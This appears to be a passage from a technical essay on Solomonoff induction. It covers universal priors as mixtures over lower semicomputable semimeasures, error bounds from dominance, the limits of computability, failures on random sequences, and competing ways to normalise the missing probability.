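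The list is complete only if every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine. Levin outlined a proof of this, and Sterkenburg (2017) gives a detailed version in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*. The proof builds a machine that reserves inputs for each output string as the estimate of its probability rises. For example, if the first estimate of ν(1) is 1/4, the machine reserves all inputs that begin with 00 for outputs that begin with 1. If the estimate rises to 5/8, it adds the inputs that begin with 01 or 100, which have probability 1/4 + 1/8.

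The inputs for the longer string 10 must come from those that the machine has already reserved for 1. If ν(10) is 1/2, the machine could use the inputs that begin with 00 or 01. If the estimate for 10 temporarily exceeds the estimate for 1, the machine reserves the inputs that are available and adds more later. Because ν(10) + ν(11) is at most ν(1), any shortage eventually shrinks towards zero. *Universal Semimeasures* (Hay, 2007) proves the same equivalence for an abstract definition of a process that turns one stream of symbols into another.

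With this list, we can define the mixture ξ with the weights from the previous section:

ξ(x) = sum over all i of 2^(−K(i)) × νᵢ(x)

A program can approximate ξ(x) from below. At stage t, it takes the first t hypotheses, multiplies its current estimate of each one's weight by its current estimate of νᵢ(x), and adds the products. These estimates never fall, so the total never falls, and ξ is therefore lower semicomputable. It is also a semimeasure, because an average of semimeasures can't gain probability when a string gets longer. So ξ belongs to the class it averages over and dominates every member of that class, including every computable measure.

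Putnam's construction doesn't produce a contradiction here. To do the opposite of what ξ predicts, a program would have to determine whether each forecast is above 1/2, and approximating ξ from below isn't enough for that. Hutter notes that prediction depends on whether ξ is computable in at least some weaker sense, and that ξ's membership in its own class isn't important in itself.

### The universal prior from coin flips

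The universal prior M(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine fed with coin flips writes output starting with x. This definition needs no explicit weights. M(x) equals the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal inputs p for x, where an input is minimal if it makes the machine write output starting with x and no shorter beginning of it does.

The minimal inputs for x are prefix-free, because if p is enough to produce x, any longer input that begins with p isn't minimal. By the Kraft inequality, the sum is at most one. It also counts each sequence of coin flips only once, so it is the probability we want.

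A simple example is a machine with two options. If its first input bit is 0, it writes 101010… forever and reads nothing more. If the first bit is 1, it copies the rest of its input. The minimal inputs for the output 1 are 0 and 11, so this output has probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The minimal inputs for the output 10 are 0 and 110, so its probability is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. The input 110 begins with 11, but this is allowed because the two are minimal for different outputs. After a 1, the predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 5/8 ÷ 3/4 = 5/6.

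We get the same forecast by mixing two hypotheses, the alternating sequence and the fair coin, with weight 1/2 each. The first input bit selects a hypothesis, and the later bits supply any randomness it requires.

A universal machine has a codeword for each monotone machine in place of the single first bit. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, use this to show that M is exactly a mixture. Every input that produces output consists of the codeword for some machine i, followed by an input for that machine. If νᵢ is the semimeasure that machine i generates, then for every string x except the empty one:

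M(x) = sum over all i of 2^(−length of codeword i) × νᵢ(x)

The codewords are prefix-free, so these weights sum to at most one.

Wood and colleagues also argue for the converse, that every mixture ξ over Levin's class is the universal prior M of some universal machine. The weights must be positive, sum to at most one and be lower semicomputable. Because they are lower semicomputable, a program can find codewords for the hypotheses by splitting each weight into powers of two as its estimate rises. For example, the estimate of a weight of 5/16 might start at 1/4 and then gain 1/16, and the Kraft–Chaitin theorem provides codewords of 2 and 4 bits for these two pieces. Earlier work had shown only that M and ξ agree up to constant factors. The exact equality fails for the empty string, since M always gives it probability one and ξ always gives it less.

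The proof had a gap, which Sterkenburg pointed out and repaired in 2017. Many machines generate the same semimeasure, and the construction needs only one of them for each hypothesis, so it might leave out some machines and the machine it builds might not be universal. However, any universal machine generates some semimeasure on the list, so we can use the universal machine for that hypothesis. The machine we build can then imitate all others through it.

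Sterkenburg's paper also shows that the weights 2^(−K(i)) aren't special. We can write every universal prior M as a mixture with computable weights that sum to exactly one, or as a mixture with weights that are at least a constant times 2^(−K(i)). The second is possible because the mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)) is itself a hypothesis on the list, say number k. If we distribute the weight of hypothesis k over all the hypotheses in proportion to 2^(−K(i)), the mixture stays the same. Hutter had argued that 2^(−K(i)) is the best choice of weights, essentially because no other lower semicomputable weights exceed it by more than a constant factor. Sterkenburg calls this optimality meaningless, since every universal mixture has a version with such weights.

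The input bits don't even have to come from a fair coin. Sterkenburg proves that a biased coin, such as one that lands heads nine times in ten, leads to the same set of universal priors, although a given prior may need a different universal machine. The same is true for any computable measure on the inputs that gives every infinite sequence probability zero and every machine's codeword positive probability.

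Some semimeasures belong to Levin's class and dominate all of it, but aren't mixtures over it. Wood and colleagues show that a mixture must lose some probability after every string, because it includes programs that stop there. If we set such a mixture's probabilities for the strings 0 and 1 to 1/2 each and halve its probabilities for all longer strings, the result loses no probability at the first bit, so it can't be a mixture over the class. It still dominates every hypothesis in the class, with constants half as large.

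### The computability of the forecasts

M is lower semicomputable but not computable, because a computable M would dominate all computable measures, which is impossible by Putnam's argument. The forecast M(x1)/M(x) is limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter proved that it isn't lower semicomputable.

Their proof uses sequences in which every bit appears twice in a row. If M's forecasts were lower semicomputable, Levin's class would include a hypothesis that copies them for the first bit of each pair and assigns probability 1 to the second bit matching the first. M would have to dominate this hypothesis, which is possible only if M's forecasts for the second bits approach certainty. But an earlier theorem gives an incomputable sequence of this kind on which those forecasts do not approach certainty.

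Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that doesn't need this theorem. Suppose a program could approximate M's forecasts from below. The sequence 1111… is computable, so after enough 1s, M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. A program could then find such a point by calculating lower bounds on this probability for runs of every length in parallel until one exceeds 1/2. If this happens for a run of five 1s, the program writes 111110. It then looks for a further run of 1s after which M's forecast for a 1 is again above 1/2, writes that run, and adds another 0.

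Each search succeeds, because the bits written so far followed by endless 1s would also be a computable sequence. The program therefore runs forever and writes a computable sequence, so M's forecasts should converge to the correct bits. But it writes each 0 just when M gives a 1 more than half the probability, so the forecasts don't converge. So no program can approximate M's forecasts from below.

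This is essentially Putnam's original construction. His second condition was weaker than full computability, requiring only that we could calculate how many more confirming cases would raise the probability of the next one above 1/2. Lower bounds are enough, because they can confirm that a probability is above 1/2, even though they can never confirm that it isn't. A similar search works with upper bounds, by waiting until the upper bound on the forecast for a 0 falls below 1/2, so the forecasts are not upper semicomputable either.

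Anyone using these forecasts has to stop the calculation at some point in each round. Sterkenburg argues that this leads to a dilemma. If a program decides when to stop, for example after 2ⁿ steps in round n, the resulting predictor is computable, so there is a computable sequence that it never learns. If no program can make the decision, then being able to approximate the forecasts with a program doesn't make them usable in practice.

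Sterkenburg also asks why we shouldn't return to the mixture over all computable measures, if the predictor will be incomputable anyway. That mixture loses no probability, and it rests on a more natural assumption about the data. One reason to prefer M is that the other mixture is even harder to calculate directly. Doing so requires knowing which programs return an answer for every string, and no program can make guesses about this that always settle on the right answer.

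### Classes that contain a dominating element

Expanding the class of hypotheses to all limit-computable measures doesn't help, because every limit-computable predictor fails to learn some limit-computable sequence. Hutter proves this with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. A function is limit-computable exactly when a program with access to this oracle can calculate it to any requested accuracy. Putnam's argument applies to programs with the oracle just as it does to ordinary programs.

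In the 2003 paper, Hutter compares seven classes of measures and semimeasures. For each of the 49 ordered pairs, he determines whether the first class contains an element that dominates everything in the second. Only the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains an element that dominates the whole class.

Larger classes with this property exist outside the seven. Jürgen Schmidhuber found one, the class of cumulatively enumerable semimeasures, which also contains its own mixture. There is no largest class that a limit-computable semimeasure can dominate. For any such semimeasure, there is a limit-computable measure that it does not dominate, and the average of the two dominates both that measure and everything the original semimeasure dominates.

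Hutter has separate classes for values that a program can calculate exactly and values that it can calculate to any desired accuracy. The table merges these classes because the answers are the same for both.

| Class | Does it contain an element that dominates the whole class? | Which of Hutter's classes contain such an element? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable measures | No | Lower semicomputable semimeasures; limit-computable measures and semimeasures |
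| Computable semimeasures | No | Lower semicomputable semimeasures; limit-computable measures and semimeasures |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes | Lower semicomputable semimeasures; limit-computable measures and semimeasures |
| Limit-computable measures | No | None |
| Limit-computable semimeasures | No | None |

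## Why a computable random world is always in the mixture

Every computable measure belongs to Levin's class, since a program that can calculate probabilities to any accuracy can also approximate them from below. The mixture therefore includes every random world whose probabilities a program can calculate. There is also a direct proof, which turns a program for such a world's measure μ into an input for the universal machine. The length of this input limits how much the predictor can lose by not knowing μ.

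In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) distinguish two kinds of input to a universal machine. A deterministic program fixes the whole output. A random world enters the mixture as the other kind, a sampler, which consists of code followed by bits that the machine uses as random numbers.

### Turning fair coin flips into a biased coin

Suppose the environment is a coin that shows 1 with probability 1/3. We want a monotone machine that reads fair coin flips and writes tosses of this biased coin.

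The machine treats its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Numbers from 0 to 1/3 stand for a first toss of 1, and numbers from 1/3 to 1 stand for a first toss of 0. Each input bit halves the range where the number can lie, and the machine writes a symbol once the whole range falls within that symbol's part.

If the input begins with 00, the number is between 0 and 1/4, so the machine writes 1. If the input begins with 1, the number is at least 1/2, so the machine writes 0. If the input begins with 01, the number is between 1/4 and 1/2, a range that includes 1/3, so the machine reads another bit. If that bit is 1, the number is at least 3/8 and the machine writes 0. If it is 0, the range still includes 1/3 and the machine keeps reading.

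The shortest inputs that make the machine write a 1 first are 00, 0100, 010100 and so on. Their probabilities add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, as required. The shortest inputs that make it write a 0 first are 1, 011, 01011 and so on, with a total probability of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. Only the endless input 010101…, which is 1/3 in binary, never produces any output, and coin flips generate it with probability zero. After n flips, only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs leaves the first symbol undecided, so the machine reads 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 flips on average before writing it.

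For the second toss, the machine divides each part again in the same proportions. The numbers from 0 to 1/9 stand for 11, those from 1/9 to 1/3 for 10, those from 1/3 to 5/9 for 01, and the rest for 00. It does the same for later tosses, and one input bit sometimes determines several of them.

| Input read | Range of the number | Output so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1/2 | nothing |
| 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 0 |
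| 00 | 0 to 1/4 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/4 to 1/2 | nothing |
| 11 | 3/4 to 1 | 000 |
| 011 | 3/8 to 1/2 | 01 |
| 0100 | 1/4 to 5/16 | 1000 |

The same construction works for any computable measure μ. Each string x gets an interval of length μ(x), and the intervals for x0 and x1 exactly fill the interval for x, because μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). The output begins with x when the input number falls in x's interval, which happens with probability μ(x). If μ is deterministic, every prefix of its one possible sequence gets the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the coin flips don't affect the output.

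μ must be computable so that the machine can find the endpoints of the intervals. In general the machine can only approximate them, so it waits until its approximations guarantee that the number lies inside an interval. It may wait forever if the number is exactly an endpoint, but this has probability zero because there are only countably many endpoints. Levin's *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), a translation of his 1971 dissertation, proves that the method works for every computable measure. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) uses the same left-to-right division for a machine that prints a single whole number and stops. Sterkenburg gives a detailed construction for Levin's larger class, which can't fix the intervals in advance because the estimates of the probabilities keep rising.

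### The cost of a header

The universal machine can run this construction after reading a header of K(μ) + c bits. The first c bits are a fixed instruction, the same for every μ, to read an index and run the interval construction for the measure with that index. The remaining K(μ) bits are the shortest program that prints an index of μ.

Coin flips spell out this header with probability 2^(−K(μ)−c). The flips that follow are still fair and don't depend on the earlier ones, so the machine then writes output that begins with x with probability μ(x). Other inputs may also produce x, but they can only add to the total. For every string x, we therefore have:

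M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)−c) × μ(x)

So M dominates every computable measure. Levin's dissertation already makes this argument, but its header doubles every bit of the index i, which reduces the weight to about 1/i².

Suppose the header for our biased coin has 120 bits. A typical string of 1,000 tosses has a probability of about 2⁻⁹¹⁸ under the true coin, so M gives it at least about 2⁻¹⁰³⁸. The header lowers this bound by a factor of 2¹²⁰, regardless of the number of tosses.

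Hutter describes another way to interpret the same sum, in which every hypothesis is deterministic. The header and the coin flips after it form a program that prints one particular sequence of tosses, and M adds up the weights of all such programs. After any run of tosses, a third of the remaining weight from this header belongs to programs that write a 1 next, and two thirds to programs that write a 0. Together they give the biased coin's forecast, so a mixture of deterministic programs is enough to represent a random world.

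### From dominance to a limit on errors

Because M dominates μ, its log-loss exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) + c bits on every string. The error bounds use natural logarithms, so their losses are in nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so the excess is at most K(μ) ln 2 nats plus a constant. If K(μ) = 100 bits, the bound is about 69 nats, ignoring the constant.

The next step is to split the total into rounds. Suppose the true probability that the next symbol is 0 is p, and M's forecast is q. If M's two forecasts add up to one, its expected excess loss in this round is:

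p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ 2(p − q)²

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, for example, the left side is 0.0204 and the right side is 0.02. The inequality holds in general because both sides are zero when q = p, and the left side grows at least as fast as the right as q moves away from p. The left side grows at the rate |q − p|/(q(1 − q)) and the right side at the rate 4|q − p|, and q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4. M's forecasts add up to less than one, but this makes its forecast for a 1 smaller than 1 − q and its loss larger, so the inequality still holds.

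Adding up the rounds gives the theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978, which Hutter calls the central result of the theory. If the data come from a computable measure μ, the expected sum of the squared errors (p − q)² over all rounds is at most ½ K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite expectation, so the errors approach zero with probability one.

For K(μ) = 100, the expected sum is at most 34.66. Every round with an error above 0.1 contributes more than 0.01, so the expected number of such rounds is less than 34.66/0.01 = 3,466. Each bit of the neglected constant would add about 35 to this limit. If we count errors above 0.01 instead, the limit is a hundred times higher.

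A bound on the expected total error doesn't rule out a much larger total in a particular run, but Hutter and Muchnik (2007) show in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* that this is extremely unlikely. They measure the error in each round by summing the squared differences between the square roots of the true and predicted probabilities. In our example, the expected number of rounds with an error of at least 0.01 is at most 6,931, and the probability of 8,931 or more such rounds is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

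The predictor's decisions are also nearly as good as those of someone who knows μ. Suppose the task is to guess each toss of the biased coin, and the loss is the number of wrong guesses. The best strategy is always to guess 0, which is wrong a million times on average in three million tosses. Hutter proves a bound which implies that the square root of M's expected loss exceeds the square root of the best possible expected loss by at most √(2 × 69.3), or about 11.8. Following M therefore leads to at most about 1,024,000 wrong guesses on average, or 2.4% more than the minimum.

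Hutter also notes that for most environments, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. We can see why from the sequences that start with 100 arbitrary bits and continue with 0s forever. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and any predictor gets 50 of the first 100 bits wrong on average across them. Most of these sequences have no program much shorter than 100 bits.

### Complicated members of simple families

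K(μ) greatly overstates how hard some environments are to learn. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is close to 1/3 but has 300 decimal digits with no pattern. Describing it takes about 1,000 bits, but predicting the tosses well doesn't require all those digits.

The mixture also contains a sampler that picks the chance of heads at random and then tosses a coin with that chance, which makes the same forecasts as Laplace's rule. By a standard formula that Hutter gives, its expected log-loss after a million tosses exceeds the true coin's by about 6.7 nats, or less than 10 bits. M's log-loss exceeds the sampler's by at most the length of the sampler's header. Because M dominates both hypotheses, we can use whichever gives the smaller bound, and the 1,000-bit description does so only after an astronomical number of tosses.

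An exact chance of heads has infinitely many digits, so the machine can't finish choosing it before starting to write. Troiani and Murfet's machine therefore chooses the parameter gradually. Before each round, it narrows the parameter down to a smaller cell and uses the cell's centre for that round's probabilities. The cell in round t is so small that moving the parameter within it changes the logarithm of the next outcome's probability by at most 1/t². These changes add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so the total log-loss stays within 1.65 nats of the loss from an exact choice, however long the data.

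If the data are independent draws from a distribution in a computable family that meets some smoothness conditions, M's excess log-loss grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of observations. This holds even for families with many parameters. In ordinary statistical models, the factor is half the number of parameters. Unlike the bound from K(μ), this one keeps growing, but it doesn't depend on how long the exact parameter values take to describe.

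### Deterministic worlds

If a program of k bits prints the whole sequence, the bound is simpler and needs no interval construction or expected values. Coin flips produce that program with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so M assigns every initial segment of the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ.

M's probability for the sequence starts at 1, and each new symbol multiplies it by the forecast that M gave to that symbol. If that forecast was 1/2 or less, the probability at least halves. With k = 100, the probability never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so this can happen at most 100 times. M can give the correct symbol a forecast below 0.9 at most 657 times, because 658 such forecasts would bring the probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound for random worlds allowed over 3,000 errors of this size.

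The forecasts for the distant future also become reliable. The probability M gives to the first n symbols never rises as n grows, and it can't fall below 2⁻ᵏ, so it approaches some positive limit. Once it is close to that limit, M gives the entire correct continuation a conditional probability close to 1. Unlike Laplace's rule, M therefore eventually assigns a probability close to 1 to every future raven being black.

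### When the errors happen

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. For example, a sequence could have 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, then 100 patternless bits, then zeros forever. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has a short description, so the sequence has a program of not much more than 100 bits. A predictor could get an enormous number of bits right and then do no better than chance on the next hundred. Hutter acknowledges that after a given number of observations, such bounds guarantee nothing about the next observation.

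Hutter finds only a weak guarantee for individual rounds, which allows M's forecasts to get worse at some of them. On a sequence that has contained only 1s so far, the probability M gives to a 0 after n symbols is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because a program that prints n ones and then a zero has to specify n. The number 2²⁰ has a short description, while most numbers of similar size need about 20 bits or more. M therefore gives a 0 a higher probability after exactly 2²⁰ ones than after most nearby numbers of ones. These probabilities have a finite sum over all n, so high peaks are rare. Hutter adds that if we don't know exactly when the sequence started, we have to average over the possible starting points, which smooths out the peaks.

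M can also greatly overestimate the probability of rare events. Hutter and Muchnik describe an environment that produces a 1 in round n with probability 1/(2n³), regardless of what came before. It has a 45% chance of never producing a 1. If no 1 has appeared, M's forecast for a 1 in round n is about 2^(−K(n)), which is at least a constant times 1/n². The true probability and the forecast both approach zero, so their difference does too. But M's forecast is too high by a factor that grows without limit, which would matter to someone pricing insurance against the event. For the symbols that actually occur, however, the ratio of the forecast to the true probability approaches one, with probability one.

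### Random sequences on which M fails

Convergence with probability one still allows exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. We could hope that the only exceptions are sequences that look wrong for μ, such as an endless run of heads from a fair coin. The usual way to make this precise uses Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is random in this sense if it passes every test for patterns that a program can carry out, including the law of large numbers. Equivalently, M's probability for any beginning of the sequence never exceeds μ's by more than some constant factor. A sequence drawn from μ is random in this sense with probability one.

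Hutter and Muchnik show that M can fail even on one of these sequences. They take the fair coin as the true environment and build a sequence α one bit at a time. The n-th bit is 0 if M then assigns the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. Choosing 1 also keeps the probability below 2⁻ⁿ, because M assigns the first n − 1 bits at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, and more than 2⁻ⁿ of that goes to the string ending in 0. M therefore never assigns the beginning of α a higher probability than the fair coin does, so α is random.

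The construction then uses a hypothesis ν that exploits how α was built. It gives the fair coin's probabilities to the sequences before α in dictionary order and nothing to the sequences after it. A program can approximate ν from below because, as the estimates of M rise, some 0s in the estimate of α change to 1s. This moves the estimate later in the order, which only adds to the sequences before it.

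Suppose α has a 0 followed by a 1. If we replace that 0 with a 1, every continuation comes after α, so ν gives the replacement no probability and the original 0 probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik mix eight parts of ν with one part of M. The mixture still dominates Levin's class, but wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, it gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3. The pair 01 makes up about a quarter of all pairs of neighbouring bits in α, so the forecasts never settle at the fair coin's 1/2.

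This left open whether a better choice of universal machine could avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, prove that it can't, because every universal mixture fails on some sequence that is random for the fair coin. They leave open the case of semimeasures that dominate the class without being mixtures over it. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends Hutter and Muchnik's result to other computable environments, such as our biased coin, in which the probability of each next symbol stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

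I don't think these failures weaken Solomonoff's theorem much as a result about prediction.

A fair coin has probability zero of producing a sequence on which M fails, such as α. Lattimore and Hutter also cite Miyabe's proof that M converges on every sequence that stays random when the tests for randomness may use a halting oracle. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one.

Hutter and Muchnik avoid the exceptions with a different predictor, a lower semicomputable semimeasure whose forecasts converge to the true ones on every random sequence of every computable environment. But it does not dominate Levin's class, and Lattimore and Hutter note that nobody knows how fast it converges.

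### Good forecasts without the true program

M's forecasts can become accurate even if the true environment is never identified. Hutter makes prediction the goal and skips identifying a model. Identification is difficult partly because many programs define the same measure and so cannot be distinguished by any data. Even two different measures can both remain plausible no matter how much data is observed.

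Suppose one environment produces a 1 in round n with probability 1/(2n³), another always produces 0, and the two start with equal weights. If the data contain only 0s, the first environment gives them a probability that falls towards 0.45, while the second always gives them probability 1. Their weights therefore approach 0.45/1.45 = 0.31 and 1/1.45 = 0.69. If the first environment is the true one, the false hypothesis still keeps more than twice the weight of the true one, however many more 0s appear.

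The forecasts are hardly worse, because the two environments assign increasingly similar probabilities. By round 100, their probabilities for a 1 differ by only one in two million. The data do separate hypotheses that keep making clearly different forecasts, such as coins with different biases. But if hypotheses come to make the same forecasts on the actual data, the mixture's weights may never single out one of them, even if their forecasts would have differed on other data. This matters more for an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

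### Locating the observer

The environment μ in the theorem is the process that generates the predictor's data. It can be much more complex than the laws of physics. A short program might simulate a universe, but its output would not begin with the readings of one particular camera. To produce those readings, the program must also specify where and when to find the camera in the simulation, and how to turn the camera's state into bits.

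Suppose the laws take 100 bits and the simulation contains 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) possible camera positions. Specifying one position takes about 60 more bits, unless some special feature allows a shorter description. Using a sampler that chooses the position at random doesn't remove this penalty, because its coin flips select the right position with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. Going from 100 to 160 bits raises the limit on the expected excess log-loss from 69 to 111 nats, and the limit on the expected number of errors above 0.1 from 3,466 to about 5,545.

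If several positions produce exactly the same data, their weights add up. A thousand such positions would reduce the cost by about 10 bits.

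## Missing probability and the ways to normalise it

Solomonoff's error bound requires only dominance, so it holds even though M's probabilities for the two possible next bits sum to less than one. The missing probability still changes the forecasts, and researchers disagree about what it means. The prior weights can also sum to less than one, but this has a different cause and is harmless.

### Weights that sum to less than one

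As we saw with the three coins, a constant factor in the prior weights cancels out of every forecast, so we don't need to divide the weights by their total. We couldn't do so exactly anyway, because the total, like Ω, can only be approximated from below. If a program could calculate the total to any accuracy, it could raise its lower estimates of the individual weights until their sum was within a millionth of the total. No estimate is ever too high, so each would then be within a millionth of the true weight. The same method would work for any accuracy, so the weights 2^(−K(i)) would be computable, and we have already seen that they aren't.

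Other weights, such as 1/(i(i+1)), sum to exactly one, and every universal prior M equals a mixture with computable weights that also sum to one. M still loses probability as strings get longer, because the loss comes from the hypotheses rather than the weights.

### Programs that stop writing

Suppose a mixture contains three programs. The first writes 0s forever and has weight 1/2, the second writes 1s forever and has weight 1/4, and the third writes a single 0 and then stops, and has weight 1/8.

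The mixture gives the string 0 a probability of 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and the string 00 a probability of 1/2. After a 0, the forecast for another 0 is 1/2 ÷ 5/8 = 0.8, and the forecast for a 1 is zero. The remaining 0.2 is the posterior weight of the program that has stopped.

Rescaling the prior weights to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 makes them sum to one, but the forecast for another 0 is still 4/7 ÷ 5/7 = 0.8. To close the gap, we have to rescale the forecasts. The forecasts for 0 and 1 are 0.8 and 0, and dividing each by their sum gives another 0 a probability of 1.

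If a second 0 arrives, the third program's weight falls to zero and the gap disappears. M's gap never disappears completely, but it approaches zero with probability one if the data come from a computable measure, because M's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities, which sum to one.

### Solomonoff's normalisation

Solomonoff rescaled the forecasts in every round. His normalised prior starts at 1 for the empty string, and for each string x and next bit b:

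M_norm(xb) = M_norm(x) × M(xb) ÷ (M(x0) + M(x1))

If M's forecasts are 0.6 and 0.2, normalising them gives 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their ratio the same. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes this roughly as ignoring the hypotheses that make no prediction in the current round and reweighting the others. A program that will stop later still counts until it stops.

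M_norm(x) is never smaller than M(x). The two are equal for the empty string. Suppose M_norm(x) ≥ M(x) for some string x. M(x0) + M(x1) is at most M(x), so replacing this sum with M(x) can only make the result smaller:

M_norm(xb) ≥ M(x) × M(xb) ÷ M(x) = M(xb)

Therefore, if the inequality holds for a string, it also holds for the string's extensions. M_norm(x) is then at least 2^(−K(μ)−c) × μ(x) for every computable measure μ, so M_norm is still dominant, with the same constant. Leike and Hutter point out that Solomonoff's theorem then applies to M_norm too.

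Normalising never increases the log-loss, because it never lowers the forecast for the bit that occurs. If the data come from a computable measure μ, the expected saving is at most K(μ) + c bits over the infinite sequence, because M's expected log-loss exceeds μ's by no more than that and no predictor has a lower expected log-loss than μ. However, normalising can increase the squared error in a single round. If the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and M's forecasts are 0.5 and 0.1, normalising changes the forecasts to 0.83 and 0.17, and the sum of the squared errors rises from 0.16 to 0.22.

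Normalising matters more when only some of the bits follow a computable rule, as Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) note in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*.

### What normalising costs

M_norm isn't lower semicomputable. If it were, it would be computable, because it is a measure and every lower semicomputable measure is computable. But M_norm dominates every computable measure, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable.

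M_norm is only limit-computable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that estimates of M_norm converge to the right value but need not get closer at each step.

Normalising M has no drawback for someone who only wants forecasts. M's own forecasts are already limit-computable but not lower semicomputable, and Leike and Hutter show that the normalised forecasts are at the same level of computability. The drawback is theoretical, because M_norm isn't in Levin's class and so no monotone machine generates it from coin flips.

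Sterkenburg asks why, if a limit-computable predictor is acceptable, we shouldn't instead mix all the limit-computable measures. One answer is that this mixture wouldn't be limit-computable, by Putnam's argument with a halting oracle, whereas M_norm is. But the question does expose a weakness, because the main reason for choosing Levin's class was that it contains its own mixture, and normalising that mixture produces a predictor outside the class.

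### Rival normalisations

Another method removes, before any data arrive, the programs whose output eventually stops. Leike and Hutter call the result the measure mixture. Its value for x is the limit, as n grows, of the sum of M(xy) over all strings y of length n. A program that writes only 50 bits contributes nothing once xy is longer than 50 bits. The remaining mixture loses no probability as strings get longer, so dividing it by a single constant turns it into a measure.

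In the three-program example, this leaves weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so the probability that the first bit is 0 is 2/3. Solomonoff's method gives 5/8 ÷ 7/8 = 5/7, because the program that writes one 0 still counts toward the prediction of the first bit. After the first 0, both methods give another 0 a probability of 1.

The measure mixture also dominates every computable measure μ. M(xy) is at least a constant times μ(xy), so the sum of M(xy) over all y of length n is at least the same constant times μ(x).

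It is harder to compute, however, because it depends on which programs write forever. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines it isn't even limit-computable. They build a machine with a special program for each number n, which writes n + 1 ones and a zero, and then another zero each time a search succeeds. The special program writes forever exactly when all of infinitely many searches succeed. They choose the searches so that no program can eventually settle on the right answer about this for every n, even if it can keep revising its guesses.

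The rest of the machine treats 0s and 1s symmetrically. If the special program writes forever, the measure mixture gives the first n + 2 bits of its output 2^(−n−2) more probability than the same bits with 0s and 1s swapped. Otherwise the two probabilities are equal. If the measure mixture were limit-computable, comparing them would produce guesses about whether the program writes forever that eventually settle on the correct answer, which is impossible.

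The two methods also differ when applied to a single hypothesis. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin but quits with probability 1/2 before each toss. The sequence ends with probability one, so removing the finite outputs leaves nothing to rescale. Solomonoff's method gives an ordinary fair coin. Sterkenburg compares the methods in *Universal Prediction* (2018) and notes that Solomonoff's keeps the ratio between the two next-bit probabilities but loses their relation to the probability of the string before them. A reflective oracle fills the gap differently from both methods.

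In *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (2013), the philosopher Douglas Campbell objects that there are many ways to normalise and no compelling reason to prefer one. He also cites a result by the logician Robert Solovay that every method changes the relative probabilities along some sequence by an unlimited factor.

Solovay's result has little bearing on computable environments, at least for Solomonoff's method. For any computable measure μ and any number k, none of the strings at which M_norm(x) first exceeds k × μ(x) is a prefix of another. Their probabilities under M_norm therefore sum to at most one, and their probabilities under μ sum to less than 1/k. So with probability at least 1 − 1/k under μ, M_norm never exceeds k × μ, and by dominance it never exceeds M by more than a fixed factor. Since k can be as large as we like, the sequences on which the ratio of M_norm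 to M grows without limit have probability zero under μ.

### A sequence that ends

Campbell wants to keep the missing probability and treat it as a forecast that the sequence will end. He imagines a black box that falls to Earth and stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. It could stamp a 0 next, stamp a 1, or never stamp anything again. M already divides its probability among these three outcomes. In the three-program example, the forecast after a 0 would be an 80% chance of another 0 and a 20% chance that the sequence is over.

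Campbell's main argument is that M dominates more environments than M_norm does. For any computable process that may stop, M gives every string and every possible ending at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. He borrows the statistician Chris Wallace's example of a machine that prints data about each stable isotope in order of atomic weight and stops after lead-208. A good predictor should be able to foresee the end of the list. Campbell adds that no real device will run forever, so a method that assumes an endless sequence never strictly applies.

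Sterkenburg objects that binary sequences are supposed to be general because we can encode anything in them, including the end of a sequence. For example, the pairs 00 and 01 could stand for the symbols 0 and 1, and 11 repeated forever could mean that the sequence has ended.

Giving the ending its own code answers Campbell's main argument. If a computable process may stop, its probability of stopping after x is ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1), which is also computable. The encoded process is then an ordinary computable measure, and M_norm dominates it. M would still lose probability on the encoded data, but this loss couldn't represent the ending, because the code already does.

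The encoding fails for some hypotheses in Levin's class, because a monotone machine may get stuck in an endless calculation, and no program can always detect this and write the code for the ending.

It is also unclear what it would mean to learn the probabilities of a process that may end. Sterkenburg considers adding a stop symbol that repeats forever once it appears. For the coin tosser who quits with probability 1/2 before each toss, the stop symbol eventually appears with probability 1, and from then on even a predictor that had learned nothing about the coin would forecast perfectly. He writes that he found no truly satisfying definition of convergence for such cases.

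### An agent that dies

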